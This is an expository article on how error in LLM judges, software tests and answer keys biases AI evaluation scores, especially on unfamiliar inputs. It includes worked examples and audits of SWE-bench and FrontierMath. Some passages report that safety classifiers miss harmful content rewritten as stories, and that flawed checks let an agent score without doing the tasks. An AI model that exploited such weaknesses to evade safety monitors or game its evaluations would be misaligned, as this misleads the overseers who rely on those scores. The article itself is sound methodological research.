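# Evaluating AI systems against reference labels that are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs

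## Reference labels, labeller error and distribution shift

To evaluate an AI system, evaluators run it on a set of inputs and report how often its outputs are correct, or good enough for the purpose. A reference label is the decision about whether a particular output meets that standard, and the labeller is whoever or whatever supplies it.

The simplest labeller is an answer key, which stores one answer per question and has a rule for matching the system's output to it. For programming tasks, the labeller is usually a test suite, which runs checks on the system's code and accepts it if every check passes. Neither suits outputs such as an essay, a customer-service reply or the record of an agent clicking through websites, so these are graded by people or by a second language model, called an LLM judge. Some judges compare two outputs and pick the better one. Others grade each output alone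 as correct or incorrect, using a rubric or a key, and the definitions below are for that case.

The reported score is the share of outputs that the labeller accepts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that this score estimates how often the judge returns the verdict "correct", rather than the system's true accuracy, which is the share of its outputs that are in fact correct. The two are equal at every level of accuracy only if the labeller makes no mistakes. This also applies to test suites and answer keys. A suite with a missing check accepts broken code, and a key with a wrong entry rejects right answers. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines built on LLM judges either treat the verdicts as ground truth or apply rules of thumb, such as pooling verdicts from several prompts, without explicitly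 modelling the judge's errors.

To measure how often a labeller errs, an evaluator needs more reliable labels for comparison. These trusted labels come from the best procedure available, often careful review by experts, and the evaluator treats them as the truth when checking a cheaper labeller. The calibration set consists of the items that have both the labeller's verdict and a trusted label. The evaluator scores the system on the test set, where most items have only the labeller's verdict. Treating trusted labels as the truth is partly a convention. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take human assessment as the ground truth and assume that the assessors agree or that a fixed protocol settles their disagreements. If the experts share a blind spot, "true accuracy" measures agreement with the experts rather than correctness.

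### Sensitivity, specificity and the Youden index

A labeller can go wrong in two directions, and one agreement rate lumps them together. Sensitivity is the probability that the labeller accepts an output that is in fact correct. Specificity is the probability that it rejects an output that is in fact incorrect. Both terms come from medical testing, and so does the arithmetic that links them to a score:

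acceptance rate = sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy)

The first product is the share of outputs that are correct and accepted by the labeller, and the second is the share that are incorrect but still accepted. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* uses the same formula for diagnostic codes in patient files. If 10% of patients had a disease and its code had a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, the records would show a prevalence of 0.07 + 0.09, or 16%. More than half of the recorded cases would be people without the disease, although the code would be correct for 88% of patients.

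The Youden index, J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It equals 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information about correctness. A judge that accepts everything has sensitivity 1 and specificity 0, so J = 0, but its verdicts are correct 80% of the time if the system is right 80% of the time. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that a judge that accepts most answers appears accurate when the system is usually right. In one of their pairings, Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5 on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro and reached the right verdict 84% of the time. GPT-5.5 answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have been right nearly as often.

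Rearranging the formula shows what J does to a score:

acceptance rate = J × true accuracy + (1 − specificity)

The raw score rises by J points for each one-point rise in true accuracy. Lee and colleagues give the true accuracy at which the two kinds of mistake cancel, making the raw score correct, as (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity). The raw score is too high below that level and too low above it. For a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, the level is 0.75.

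When labellers grade on a scale with more than two steps, a table of probabilities replaces the two error rates. The table has one entry for each pairing of true grade and assigned grade, and the evaluator needs enough calibration items in every grade to estimate the entries.

### A running example

Later sections return to the following invented example. A system answers familiar and unfamiliar items. On familiar items, the system is right 80% of the time, and the labeller accepts 95% of correct outputs (sensitivity 0.95) and rejects 95% of incorrect ones (specificity 0.95). On unfamiliar items, the system is right 40% of the time, and the labeller's sensitivity is still 0.95 but its specificity is only 0.5. The two kinds of item are the example's two regions. A region is a part of the input space, such as a topic, a difficulty band or a length of agent run, within which the labeller's error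 rates are treated as constant. Familiar items make up 90% of the calibration set and 50% of the test set.

Ignoring sampling noise, a calibration set of 1,000 items would contain 900 familiar items and 100 unfamiliar ones. On the familiar items, the system gets 720 right and 180 wrong, and the labeller accepts 684 of the right outputs and 9 of the wrong ones. On the unfamiliar items, the system gets 40 right and 60 wrong, and the labeller accepts 38 of the right outputs and 30 of the wrong ones. In total, the labeller accepts 761 outputs when 760 are correct, and it makes 77 mistakes, so it is right on 92.3% of items. An evaluator who saw only these totals would have good reason to be satisfied with the labeller.

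A test set might have 1,000 items, 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar. On the familiar items, the system produces 400 correct outputs and 100 incorrect ones, and the labeller accepts 380 of the correct outputs and 5 of the incorrect ones. On the unfamiliar items, the system produces 200 correct outputs and 300 incorrect ones, and the labeller accepts 190 of the correct outputs and 150 of the incorrect ones. The reported score is therefore 0.725, while the true accuracy is 0.60.

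| | Familiar items | Unfamiliar items | Calibration set (90% familiar) | Test set (50% familiar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.760 | 0.600 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.838 | 0.613 |
| Youden index | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.788 | 0.563 |
| Acceptance rate (raw score) | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.761 | 0.725 |
| Agreement with the truth | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.923 | 0.815 |

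The near-perfect match on the calibration set is a coincidence that depends on the mix of inputs. The labeller wrongly rejected 38 outputs there and wrongly accepted 39, so the errors almost cancelled out. The calibration set's pooled error rates put the crossing point at 0.765, close to the system's accuracy of 0.760. On the test set, wrong rejections fall to 30 and wrong acceptances rise to 155.

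The score is also least informative where the system is weakest. The system's accuracy falls from 0.80 on familiar items to 0.40 on unfamiliar ones, but its acceptance rate falls only from 0.77 to 0.68, so comparing the raw scores for the two groups would show only a modest dip.

Real judges can be at least this uneven. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) cite an earlier analysis of web-agent runs, which they did not rerun. It found that three judges had sensitivity of 0.84 or more on the shortest third of runs and below 0.48 on the longest third. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that one judge's agreement with people, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a random sample and 0.04 on cases the judge itself had flagged. Selecting cases this way makes the second figure look worse than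 it might on a neutral choice of hard cases.

### Random error and error tied to a region

Suppose that the labeller in the example had sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 everywhere. It would still mislabel one output in twenty, but at random among the correct outputs and among the incorrect ones. The calibration score would be 0.734 against a true accuracy of 0.760, and the test score 0.590 against 0.600. The system's accuracy falls by 16 points between the two sets, and the score would fall by 14.4, which is 16 multiplied by J = 0.9. Random error of this kind makes individual verdicts unreliable and shrinks differences between scores, but a better system still gets a higher expected score. With the uneven labeller of the example, the score falls by only 3.6 points for the same 16-point fall in accuracy.

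Random error can still bias results, though. Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* defines misclassification as nondifferential when its rates do not depend on the outcome under study, and as differential otherwise. According to *RoB-SPEO*, a tool for assessing studies of how common workplace hazards are, even nondifferential error biases an estimated proportion up or down. In comparisons between groups, nondifferential error nearly always moves the difference towards zero, whereas differential error can move it either way. A raw accuracy score is an estimated proportion, so constant error rates bias it too, by the amounts that the formula above gives. They preserve the order of two systems, provided J is positive and the labeller treats both systems alike.

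That proviso often fails when error depends on the region of inputs. Ameur and colleagues observe that although a judge reads the record of an agent's run and not the agent's name, agents produce different kinds of runs, so a judge whose errors vary with the kind of run will in effect treat agents differently. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a small difference in judge error makes an improvement look like a regression. A judge has sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 on the old version of a product. The new version is right 65% of the time, a true improvement of 2.0 percentage points. Equal error on both versions would shrink the measured gain to 1.7 points. If the judge is three points less sensitive to the new version's outputs, the measured effect falls by a further 1.95 points (0.03 × 0.65), to −0.25 points.

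A larger test set reduces sampling noise but leaves this systematic error unchanged, and Schultzberg notes that extra tasks only make the biased result more precise. In the running example, a conventional 95% interval from 1,000 test items would run from about 0.70 to 0.75. With a million items, it would narrow around 0.725. Both intervals would exclude the true value of 0.60.

### Three changes between calibration and test

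The two sets in the example had the same labeller and the same system, and differed only in their proportions of familiar and unfamiliar items. A change in these proportions is one of three changes that people call distribution shift, and the three need different remedies.

A useful way to separate them comes from Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, who write the distribution of the data as a product of parts and let one part change while the rest stay fixed. Their subject is medical prediction, where it matters whether a new hospital has different patients or has doctors who order different tests for the same patients. An evaluation with a labeller splits in the same manner:

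P(region) × P(correct given region) × P(accepted given correctness and region)

*The mix of inputs changes.* Only the first factor changes here, as in the running example. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and inputs unlike those used to build or check the labeller are out of distribution. The labeller's overall error rates change even though its behaviour on each kind of item stays the same. Pooled specificity is an average over the incorrect outputs in a set, so it fell from 0.838 on the calibration set to 0.613 on the test set as unfamiliar items went from a quarter of the incorrect outputs to three quarters.

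*The share of correct outputs changes.* The items and the labeller stay the same, but the system being tested is weaker. For example, it might be right on 60% of familiar items where the old one was right on 80%. With sensitivity and specificity still at 0.95, the acceptance rate on those items falls from 0.77 to 0.59. Lee and colleagues think this kind of change, called prevalence shift, is common because trusted labels are expensive, so evaluators collect a calibration set once, often to study the judge's mistakes, and keep using it while new test data arrive in batches of varying difficulty. By definition, prevalence shift leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged. But it does change the chance that an accepted output is correct, because that chance depends on the share of all outputs that are correct. A correction that relies on that chance therefore gives wrong results.

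In the running example, the overall share of correct outputs also falls, from 0.76 to 0.60, so an evaluator who saw only the totals could mistake the example for prevalence shift. The two differ in whether the pooled error rates stay constant, which the evaluator cannot determine from counts of accepted outputs.

*The labeller's behaviour on a given kind of input changes.* Imagine that a newer system is still right on 80% of familiar items, but its wrong answers are more plausible, so the labeller's specificity on those items drops from 0.95 to 0.70. The acceptance rate rises from 0.77 to 0.82 with no gain in accuracy. A new judge model or a reworded grading prompt could have a similar effect. Ameur and colleagues assume that this kind of change does not happen. In their analysis, runs with the same features and the same actual outcome have the same chance of acceptance, whichever agent produced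 them. Fiedler's measurements are a reason to check this assumption. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large had an estimated J of 0.38 when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 when it graded answers from Gemma 3 12B.

That gap can reflect a change of mix or a change of behaviour, depending on how finely the regions are drawn. If "biology" is a single region, the judge's error rates differ between the two models. If the answers were split further, by length or by type of mistake, the judge might have the same error rates for both models within each smaller region, and the gap would come from the models having different proportions of answers in each. Finer regions make constant error rates more plausible but leave fewer trusted labels in each region.

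Calibration data can also contain no unfamiliar items. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that an evaluator can reweight events that occur in existing data, but cannot use those data to assess situations that never occur in them. For example, records from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will perform in intensive care. Evaluating a labeller likewise requires support, meaning enough calibration items in every region where the test set has items. The running example has some support, but not much. A calibration set of 200 items would include 20 unfamiliar ones, of which about 12 would be incorrect outputs, so the specificity estimate for half of the test set would be based on only about 12 cases. If the calibration set had contained only familiar items, the labeller would have agreed with the truth 95% of the time, and the data would have given no sign that its specificity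 on unfamiliar items was 0.50.

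## Where LLM judges lose accuracy

When developers release an LLM judge, they usually report a high rate of agreement with human labels on one collection of outputs. Other researchers have tested judges on more unusual outputs, such as unfamiliar styles, longer records, answers from better models and questions that the judge itself gets wrong. Several of these studies used equal numbers of good and bad outputs, which makes accuracy the average of sensitivity and specificity, so an accuracy of 50% means a Youden index of 0.

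### Unusual outputs

Safety testers send a model prompts designed to draw out harmful text, and a judge counts how often the prompts succeed. The resulting outputs can be distorted in ways that ordinary harmful answers are not. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) tested whether judges remain accurate on these outputs. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and collected outputs from four open-weight models under five testing procedures. People graded 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted grades of 3 and above as harmful. The grades measured willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 assignments by hired labellers and agreed with 95% of the decisions on whether an output was harmful.

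Four specialised safety judges then classified a balanced subset of 2,746 outputs. When the models received the requests unaltered, HarmBench's own judge was right on 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. A badly placed cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" could explain these figures, so the researchers also computed the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on the cut-off, and it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guesswork. On outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the testing procedures, so no cut-off would have made its scores reliable.

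The researchers conclude that judges in this setting do "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" on average. That conclusion is too broad because of how they chose outputs for labelling. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, first scored every output, and people labelled only the ones it had flagged as harmful. Most attempts end in a refusal, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. StrongREJECT had therefore flagged every item in the balanced subset, but half were harmless. A judge that copied StrongREJECT would score exactly 50% on the subset, whatever its accuracy on all outputs. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 outputs were harmful, and that StrongREJECT flagged 950 of those along with 950 harmless ones. It would be right on 99% of all outputs and on 50% of the labelled ones. Epidemiologists call this distortion verification bias.

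The full set of labels needs similar care. It contains 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless outputs, although the paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless. On these counts, about 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were right. Flags are often wrong when the thing sought is rare, as in the earlier example of diagnostic codes, so this figure is less damning than it sounds.

The study is still informative because the four judges under test were not copies of StrongREJECT. If their mistakes had been unrelated to StrongREJECT's, their sensitivity and specificity would have been the same on flagged outputs as on all outputs. Near-chance accuracy means either that the judges are poor on such outputs in general or that they tend to make the same mistakes as StrongREJECT. The labels cannot fully separate these explanations, but there is direct evidence of shared mistakes. On outputs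 that all the other judges had misclassified, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. For several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

People labelled only outputs that a judge had flagged, so the low accuracies apply directly when a tester uses a second judge to confirm the first one's flags. The labels also show what share of flags were right under each testing procedure. In one comparison, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each procedure's reported success rate by this share, and the procedure with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. This correction can only lower a rate, because without labels for the unflagged outputs it cannot add back harmful ones that the judge missed.

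The 13-point gap between the two models is harder to interpret. Both sets of outputs went through the same filter, but StrongREJECT may have made different mistakes on each model, which would affect how hard the remaining outputs were to classify.

### Style

The outputs in that study differed in many ways at once. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test by changing only the style. They took 100 human-labeled outputs, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. New human labels matched the original ones on at least 99% of the rewritten outputs, so the rewriting had barely changed how harmful they were.

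Bulleted lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges, the news style had mixed effects, and stories reduced accuracy the most. The table converts the published error rates into sensitivity (here, the share of harmful outputs that a judge flags) and specificity (the share of harmless outputs that it passes).

| Judge | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, story | Specificity, original | Specificity, story |
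|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| LLaMA Guard | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| WildGuard | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Three of the judges became more lenient, missing more harmful outputs and raising fewer false alarms. Much of this change does not show up in accuracy. WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 0.93 to 0.91, although it missed 12% of harmful stories, up from 2% of harmful originals. The share of outputs flagged, which a safety score reports, changes much more. The HarmBench judge flagged 55% of the originals and 39% of the stories, so a model that tended to answer in narrative form would look 16 points safer without being any safer.

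WildGuard's ten-point loss of sensitivity is only five extra misses out of 50 harmful outputs, so it could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the HarmBench judge's 12 extra misses.

### Newer and stronger models

New models write in new styles and make different mistakes. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied how this affects fine-tuned judges, which are models trained further on examples of grading. They trained three open models, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion. Each item paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, and a judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer whichever one came first.

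Some judges learned from the answers of older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems on a single attempt. Others learned from newer, stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. The weak and strong sets covered the same questions, so differences between questions could not explain the results. Singh and colleagues ran three tests:

- *Future-proofing.* Judges trained on weak models' answers graded those of strong models. Every judge was less accurate on the strong answers than on the weak ones, whatever the training method. Retraining on strong answers helped in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points.
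- *Backward compatibility.* Judges trained on strong models' answers graded those of weak models. They did about as well as judges trained on weak answers, and some did better.
- *New questions.* Nearly every judge was less accurate on questions missing from its training data than on new answers to questions it had trained on.

The difficulty of telling strong models' right answers from their wrong ones cannot fully explain the first result. If it did, judges trained on strong answers should have been more accurate on weak answers than on strong ones. With one exception on the mathematics problems, they were less accurate. Judges evidently lose accuracy on unfamiliar answers whether they move from weak to strong answers or from strong to weak. The loss was larger from weak to strong, so the greater difficulty of strong answers may still contribute.

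Many evaluators skip fine-tuning and give a general-purpose model a grading prompt. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, examined whether such a judge, left unchanged, grades strong coding agents as accurately as weak ones. The data came from 35 public submissions, which ran the same simple agent program with different models and settings. Three judges read 250 real software issues and the agents' patches (proposed code changes), and predicted whether each patch would resolve its issue. The reference labels came from each software project's own tests.

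The judges accepted a larger share of failed patches from stronger agents than from weaker ones. Stronger and weaker agents fail on different issues, but the pattern remained when Li compared failed patches for the same issue. A follow-up on the same issues tested eight configurations of a different agent program. The rank correlation of an agent's success rate averaged 0.94 with the judges' false acceptances and −0.94 with the Youden index. This is the change described earlier, in which a new system's wrong answers become more plausible and the labeller's specificity falls.

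This loss of accuracy matters most when a developer is deciding whether to release a new version. Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions in advance, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges. In eight comparisons, the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the test results were not enough to establish.

The study is observational, and the tests can be wrong. If a faulty test rejects a good patch, a judge that accepts the patch will appear to be wrong. If strong agents write more good patches that the tests reject, part of the trend would reflect errors in the tests. Li lists an independent human review of the patches as future work.

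### Long agent runs

A coding judge that reads only the final patch grades a short document, while a judge of a web agent may have to follow dozens of steps. AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025) is the main public resource for checking web-agent judges. Its test set has 1,106 runs by four web agents, and for each run an expert judged whether the agent succeeded.

The fall in sensitivity mentioned in the previous section comes from these runs. Between the shortest third of runs and the longest third, sensitivity fell from 0.840 to 0.182 for a judge labelled AER, from 0.884 to 0.364 for GPT-4o, and from 0.876 to 0.477 for GPT-4o mini. AER marked fewer than one in five successful runs as successes in the longest third, so an agent that reached its goals by long routes would get little credit.

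Ameur and colleagues do not name the analysis behind these figures, and they do not claim that length itself caused the drop. The longest third includes runs that hit a length cap, and long runs may also involve harder tasks or agents that got stuck. Ameur and colleagues have planned a test that would help, in which judges grade the same runs presented in different ways, but they have not yet carried it out.

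Li notes that Lù and colleagues found that judges overestimated agents' success overall. This is unexpected because missed successes lower a score. Judges can miss successes and still overestimate the total if they wrongly accept more failed runs than the number of successful runs they miss. In that case, the error in the total would depend on how many long runs an agent produces.

Accuracy also fell with length on a second benchmark. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) measured how well automatic evaluators graded agent runs of different lengths, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy was fairly steady below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for evaluators that compared two complete runs, probably because comparing two runs doubles the amount of text.

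A judge that loses track of a long record should end up guessing, so accuracy reliably below chance would require a tendency to prefer the wrong run. *Aligning Agents via Planning* describes two biases that could have this effect. After an error, judges tended to reward an agent for trying again, even when it repeated exactly the call that had just failed. When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges often favoured an agent that carried out the original plan.

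### Questions the judge cannot answer

LLM judges can also misgrade short, ordinary answers. In the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 sometimes misgraded answers to math questions it could solve when asked directly, because the answer under review misled it. Giving GPT-4 a reference answer reduced these failures.

*No Free Labels*, a 2025 study, looked at judges that lack the relevant knowledge. It introduced BFF-Bench, a set of finance questions, and collected human correctness labels for 1,200 model responses. One question in the study's data asks for a comparison of the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting ownership in another company. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the study, judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves, and human-written reference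 answers greatly improved the judges' agreement with human annotators.

A judge that would answer a question incorrectly is likely to reject correct answers to it and accept those that repeat its own mistake. This problem is common when evaluating new models, since they may be better than the judge. According to *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025), when the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no correction method can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

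A reference answer changes the judge's job from solving the question to comparing two answers, which works best when there is one right answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested this in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* by varying only the material that judges received. References helped on single-answer questions but not on news summaries, where many summaries of one article can be acceptable. With a correct reference summary but no article, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.552, against 0.565 with neither. Providing the article raised precision, the share of the judge's complaints that point to a real error, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. This is probably because the judge treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes.

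LLM judges assessed text based on a document more accurately when they were given the document. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. Access to the source raised their balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 (a Youden index of at most 0.17) to 0.775–0.795 (at least 0.55).

In one of their examples, a user asked about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not contain enough information. A judge that received only this reply found no error in three attempts. When it also received the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

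Judges predictably do badly without the document that an answer is supposed to match, but they needed only a small part of it. The most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall (the share of real errors found) that the full source allowed. The study is a company preprint, and its measurements are more convincing than the theory behind them, because only 32 of the 81 predictions its researchers tested met the standard they had set beforehand.

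### Causes that recur

Some of these failures come from missing information. Kumar and colleagues argue that a judge, however capable, cannot recover a distinction that is absent from its input. Knowledge from training can fill some of the gaps, but it is least dependable on hard or specialised questions. On long runs, by contrast, the evidence may be in the record but not affect the verdict. Extra text alone may not explain the size of the drop in accuracy on web-agent runs. When Kumar and colleagues buried the right source among ten irrelevant documents, recall fell by only 2 to 5 points, although checking a text against a document is easier than following an agent's actions.

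When evidence is missing or hard to use, a judge may rely on features that usually accompany good or bad outputs. The direction of the error depends on which outputs have those features. A judge can accept a failed patch because it looks professional, or a pointless retry because it looks like persistence, which lowers specificity. It may miss harmful content written as a story because the usual signs of harm are absent, which lowers sensitivity.

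This account is plausible, but its details need testing. Li expected judges to accept more failed patches if they could read the agent's closing message about its own work, but in a randomised experiment, adding the message did not have that effect.

Sometimes the judge and the reference label apply different standards. In a customer-service benchmark that Li also analysed, one agent led another by nine points on the benchmark's own measure, which checks the final state of a database. One judge ranked the two agents in the opposite order because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark does not score. The evaluator has to decide whether that habit matters, because giving the judge more information would not settle the disagreement.

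Adding more judges, a common response to these problems, helps only if their mistakes differ. Schwinn and colleagues found that averaging several judges' scores did not produce a clear correlation with human ratings. Ameur and colleagues show that taking a majority vote over independent calls to one judge makes it more accurate where it is usually right and less accurate where it is usually wrong, and has no effect where it is right exactly half the time.

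In the running example, suppose the evaluator calls the labeller three times on each item and takes the majority verdict. If every item in a region has the same chance of a correct verdict, accuracies of 0.95 rise to about 0.993, but specificity on unfamiliar items stays at 0.50. The labeller now accepts nearly all the correct outputs, but it still accepts 150 incorrect outputs on unfamiliar items. Its agreement with the truth on the test set improves from 81.5% to 84.5%, but the reported score rises from 0.725 to 0.746, further from the true accuracy of 0.60.

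## Where answer keys, software tests and human experts fail

A confident style can sway an LLM judge but not an answer key or a test suite. But people write and check the keys and tests, and audits since 2025 have found many errors in those for hard tasks. Several of the audits concentrated on items that AI systems had failed, where errors are easier to find, so the reported error rates depend heavily on which items the auditors examined.

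### Software tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real issues in open-source Python projects. A system reads an issue and the project's code and proposes a change, and hidden tests check that the change fixes the issue and breaks nothing else. The project's developers wrote these tests to check one particular solution, their own fix. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and removing those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

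That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, covering the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the task description did not specify. In another 26, the tests checked for functions that the description did not mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

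One task asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of code, so that it uses Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Another task came from a code change that fixed three issues. Its description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

Both faults lower the labeller's sensitivity, because the tests reject code that does what the description asks. The 82 faulty tasks are 59.4% of the 138 audited, but only 16.4% of the full 500. The overall rate would be 16.4% if the other 362 tasks had no faults. The real rate is probably higher than that but well below 59.4%, since o3 could hardly have kept solving tasks whose tests reject most correct solutions. An audit of failures is also a poor way to find tests that accept broken code, because those faults mostly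 affect tasks that the system appears to have solved.

Tests that nobody can pass fairly do not fail every system equally. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that it had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of the software, Django. All the leading models that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for at least some tasks. A faulty test is therefore more likely to accept a correct solution from a system that has seen the original fix than from one that has not, and a gap between two systems' scores may reflect what they have memorized. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best published score had gained in the previous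 six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the 731 public tasks and systems' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Another review, in which five software engineers examined each flagged task, gave 249 (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes the result as about 30%.

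This percentage covers the whole benchmark, so it is not inflated the way the 59.4% figure is. It may be too low, because it counts any faulty task the filter missed as sound. But the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the audit does not show how often they would have found fault with an unflagged one.

"Broken" covers both tasks that accept wrong fixes and tasks that reject correct ones. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the problem the engineers chose most often was inadequate tests, which let incomplete fixes pass; the figure from the agent review was 4.1%. The scores suggest that systems can pass some of the other broken tasks too. If the remaining 24.7% in the engineers' count were impossible, no system could score above 75.3%, but the best had reached 80.3%. Either systems sometimes guessed or remembered the unstated requirements, or the engineers were too strict.

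A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports one person's audit of the complete set, which does not depend on a filter. It estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The upper figure would cap scores at 76%, which raises the same question, because a system that is familiar with an unstated class name can meet a requirement that is impossible for another system.

Checks on AI agents can fail in cruder ways. A comment on *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes findings from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a 2025 review. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the checks counted empty responses as successes, which the review estimated had overstated performance by 38%. SWE-Lancer did not fully separate agents from the stored answers, so an agent could score 100% without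 doing any of the tasks. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, underestimated performance on browser tasks by 28% because websites had changed since the developers wrote the checks. Validating those checks at release would not have revealed the fault, since the websites changed later.

### Answer keys for hard questions

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The system submits a short program that returns its answer, and grading is automatic.

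The estimated error rate in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, rose steeply over time. Epoch AI arranged second reviews of a random sample of problems and found errors in about one in 20. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) put the rate at the original release at 7%, reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, and used 10% as a cautious assumption. Seven months later, a notice on the *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version in June 2026, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports a final count of errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of them and removed 12.

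The early estimate came from a random sample, which is the right way to estimate an error rate, but it could count only the errors that its reviewers noticed. If the second reviewers applied the same standard as the 2026 audit, and the true error rate was 42% all along, they caught only about one error in eight.

Within FrontierMath, the error rate did not rise with difficulty. Epoch corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers (43%) and 19 of the 50 in the hardest (38%). But the hardest problems were more difficult to repair, and Epoch removed 14% of them, compared with less than 2% of the others.

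Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and reports that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed much the same. That fits a labeller whose sensitivity is too low by a similar amount for every system. The errors did more damage to conclusions about the level of ability. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems in the easier tiers at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that further runs would raise this to 70% at most. Subtracting 10% for errors from the remaining 30% left 20% of problems that were probably beyond the models of the time. With an error rate of 43%, the same subtraction leaves nothing, so the estimate of 20% no longer has any support. If no run had ever matched the answer to a faulty problem, the solved and faulty problems would together make up practically the whole set. Some runs probably did match, for example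 by guessing what an ambiguous question meant, in which case there were sound problems that no model had solved.

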